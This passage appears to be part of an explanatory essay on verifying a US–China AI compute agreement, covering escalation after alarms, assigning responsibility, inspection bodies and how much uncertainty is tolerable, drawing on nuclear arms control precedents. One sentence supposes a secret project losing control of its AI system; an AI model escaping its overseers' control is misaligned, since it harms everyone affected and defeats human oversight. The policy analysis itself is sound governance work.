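The rule being verified affects how many alarms need a human decision. Krass found complete bans easier to verify than numerical limits, because any sign of the banned activity is suspicious. During a total pause on training, investigators would only have to establish that training caused the alarm. Under a FLOP limit, they would also have to find out how large the run was and whether its owner had permission.

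### From an alarm to a finding

Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which starts an inquiry but does not establish a violation. The owner may have made a mistake in the declaration or changed a computing job for a legitimate reason.

Each of the escalating steps that Baker and colleagues suggest tells the verifier more and costs the inspected party more.

| Step | What the verifier does | What the inspected party risks |
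|---|---|---|
| Clarification | Asks for an explanation, perhaps through a standing commission of experts | Little, if it has a good answer |
| Focused investigation | Takes more samples, interviews more staff and devotes more intelligence to the suspicious site | Delay and disruption |
| Greater disclosure | Receives more than a yes or no from each test, and may eventually let its own inspectors read the code | Leaks of algorithms or data |
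| Pause | Asks the owner to switch off some or all clusters during the inquiry | Heavy losses, even if it is innocent |
| Partial penalty | Imposes part of a sanction, or imposes it with some probability | Punishment without proof |

A normal test might reveal one bit of information, pass or fail. Releasing a few kilobytes would give investigators much more to work with, but that might be enough to leak an algorithm. Baker and colleagues propose first letting more of the inspected party's own employees examine the declarations, starting with those who know the work best. Foreign inspectors would see the code only as a last resort.

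Partial penalties are the most questionable step, since they may punish an honest state. Baker and colleagues include them because a state might otherwise commit small violations, each too ambiguous to punish, that together amount to a large one.

Krass considered a standing commission the most important form of cooperation. Its experts would deal quietly with ambiguities and technical violations before any government made a public charge. By the 1980s the superpowers were publicly accusing each other of bad faith instead of quietly discussing ambiguous behavior, and Krass thought this destroyed much of the progress of the previous decade. A commission on AI would also have to work quickly. If a training run could finish in five weeks, the experts could not spend three months discussing it, so the parties might agree that a cluster must pause when an explanation is overdue.

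Even a proven violation may leave doubt about who is responsible. Suppose a rented cluster in the United States has been running a forbidden job. The customer may have deceived the cloud company, the company may have helped, or the government may have known what both were doing. Baker and colleagues propose using a duty to report violations as a test. A cloud company that discovers and reports its customer's violation is probably innocent, while one that should have noticed and said nothing comes under suspicion. The same reasoning applies to a government and the companies on its territory. The test works only if the company or government could have noticed the violation. A cheat might also report a minor violation to appear honest.

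Third countries also make it harder to decide whether a party has broken an agreement. The Soviet Union's allies were not parties to the treaty that banned the SS-23s, so finding the missiles in their territory did not settle whether the Soviet Union had broken it. A Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia could raise the same question about China, so an agreement should state in advance who is responsible for such chips.

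Once investigators have established a violation, the other parties have to respond, and past systems have been weakest at this step. Deep Cuts, a commission of arms control experts, cites North Korea, Iraq and Iran as cases in which states failed to respond effectively. It also distinguishes minor breaches, which may come from a local commander's mistake, from a "material breach" that defeats the purpose of the treaty. For AI, Baker and colleagues list responses ranging from resuming the forbidden work or imposing sanctions and export controls to launching cyberattacks or military strikes. All of these would also hurt the states that used them, so a violator might doubt that those states would follow through.

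### Who would run the inspections?

Panda separates two kinds of nuclear verification that AI researchers tend to mix up. The IAEA inspects individual countries to confirm that their nuclear programs are civilian. Arms control treaties let rival states check each other under negotiated rules. An agreement between the United States and China would be closer to the second kind, though the two governments would also need other countries that host chips to accept inspection.

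Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, examines which of 24 IAEA tools could work for AI. The agency compares what a state reports with what inspectors find and with other information, such as news stories and tips from other states, so a state that cheats has to keep several accounts consistent. Without any government's permission, researchers could now build one of these tools, a public database of chip shipments, model releases and company announcements. Compulsory lists of the hardware in each data center are less feasible because they require a central body with the power to demand them.

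Daley describes such a body for a deliberately demanding case, in which the United States and China must declare every training run above a certain size in advance. A technical secretariat that both governments control would compare records of chip use with chip inventories and request access to a site if they didn't match. The access would be "managed", so inspectors would see only what they needed for the inquiry. Daley warns that better AI analysis makes managed access harder to arrange, because software that finds a violation in a small amount of data can also extract more of the owner's secrets from it.

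Under joint control, if both governments have to approve each investigation, either can block an investigation of itself. But if the secretariat's staff can decide alone, each government will worry that the staff favor the other side. One way to avoid both problems is a fixed quota, like the 30 inspections over seven years proposed in 1963. Each side could use its inspections without proving its suspicions, and could save them for a year when it had more reason to worry. The host would know the maximum number of inspections it might face.

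Countries without leading AI companies could supply some of the inspectors. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* argues that a state with such companies might go easy on them or use inspections to steal from their rivals. Australia has none, and it has long hosted sensors for the nuclear test ban. The article concedes that China is unlikely to regard a US ally as neutral, so it proposes that Australia contribute to a multilateral body. Countries friendlier to Beijing would presumably have to contribute too.

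Krass was skeptical of hopes for international inspection, arguing that the superpowers had no more interest in giving up their monopoly on monitoring technology than their nuclear dominance, and that no state would knowingly let foreigners discover a violation on its territory. Krass therefore considered inspectors most promising at declared sites, where a state's willingness to admit them was itself a good sign. On this view, an inspecting body for AI could confirm compliance at known data centers, but national intelligence agencies would still do most of the searching for hidden ones.

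### How much doubt is tolerable?

Wan, Miars and colleagues argue in *Trust but Quantify* (2026) that an arms control agreement is only as strong as its ability to verify compliance. Krass gave verification a smaller role, as a tool for carrying out a decision that governments have already made for political reasons. He thought that too much emphasis on verification, with its implied distrust, could make that decision harder. Panda sees politics as the main obstacle to strong verification, and warns governments against designing it around the worst case they can imagine, because no amount of inspection would be enough against a rival that hides everything perfectly.

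AI may leave less room for error in verification than nuclear weapons did. When each superpower had thousands of warheads, a few hidden ones would have changed little, because the other side could still retaliate. Daley points out that some nuclear agreements rested on both sides accepting parity and mutual vulnerability. If a lead in AI could become a lasting monopoly, one successful violation might decide the competition, and the leading country would have little reason to accept monitoring. A violation could also harm everyone if a secret project lost control of its AI system. Governments have no experience with treaties in which a single undetected violation could be decisive.

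These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because they make different assumptions about how quickly a hidden project would produce a dangerous advantage. If a secret site with 10,000 chips would take years, a verifier with a modest chance of finding it each month would almost certainly find it in time. If the same site could do it in five weeks, the agreement would need much better detection, a lower limit on unmonitored chips or a larger margin between what it allows and what is dangerous.

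Governments also have to compare an imperfect agreement with having none. Without an agreement, the rival can train openly on millions of chips instead of secretly on 10,000. A limit that forces it to work in secret, on a fraction of its chips and with a 30% chance of discovery each month, may be worth having even though it can fail. The limit becomes dangerous if a government trusts it enough to stop preparing for the other side to cheat. Much of that preparation, such as strengthening defenses against cyberattacks, needs no agreement. LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* that governing AI at home is the harder and more urgent task.
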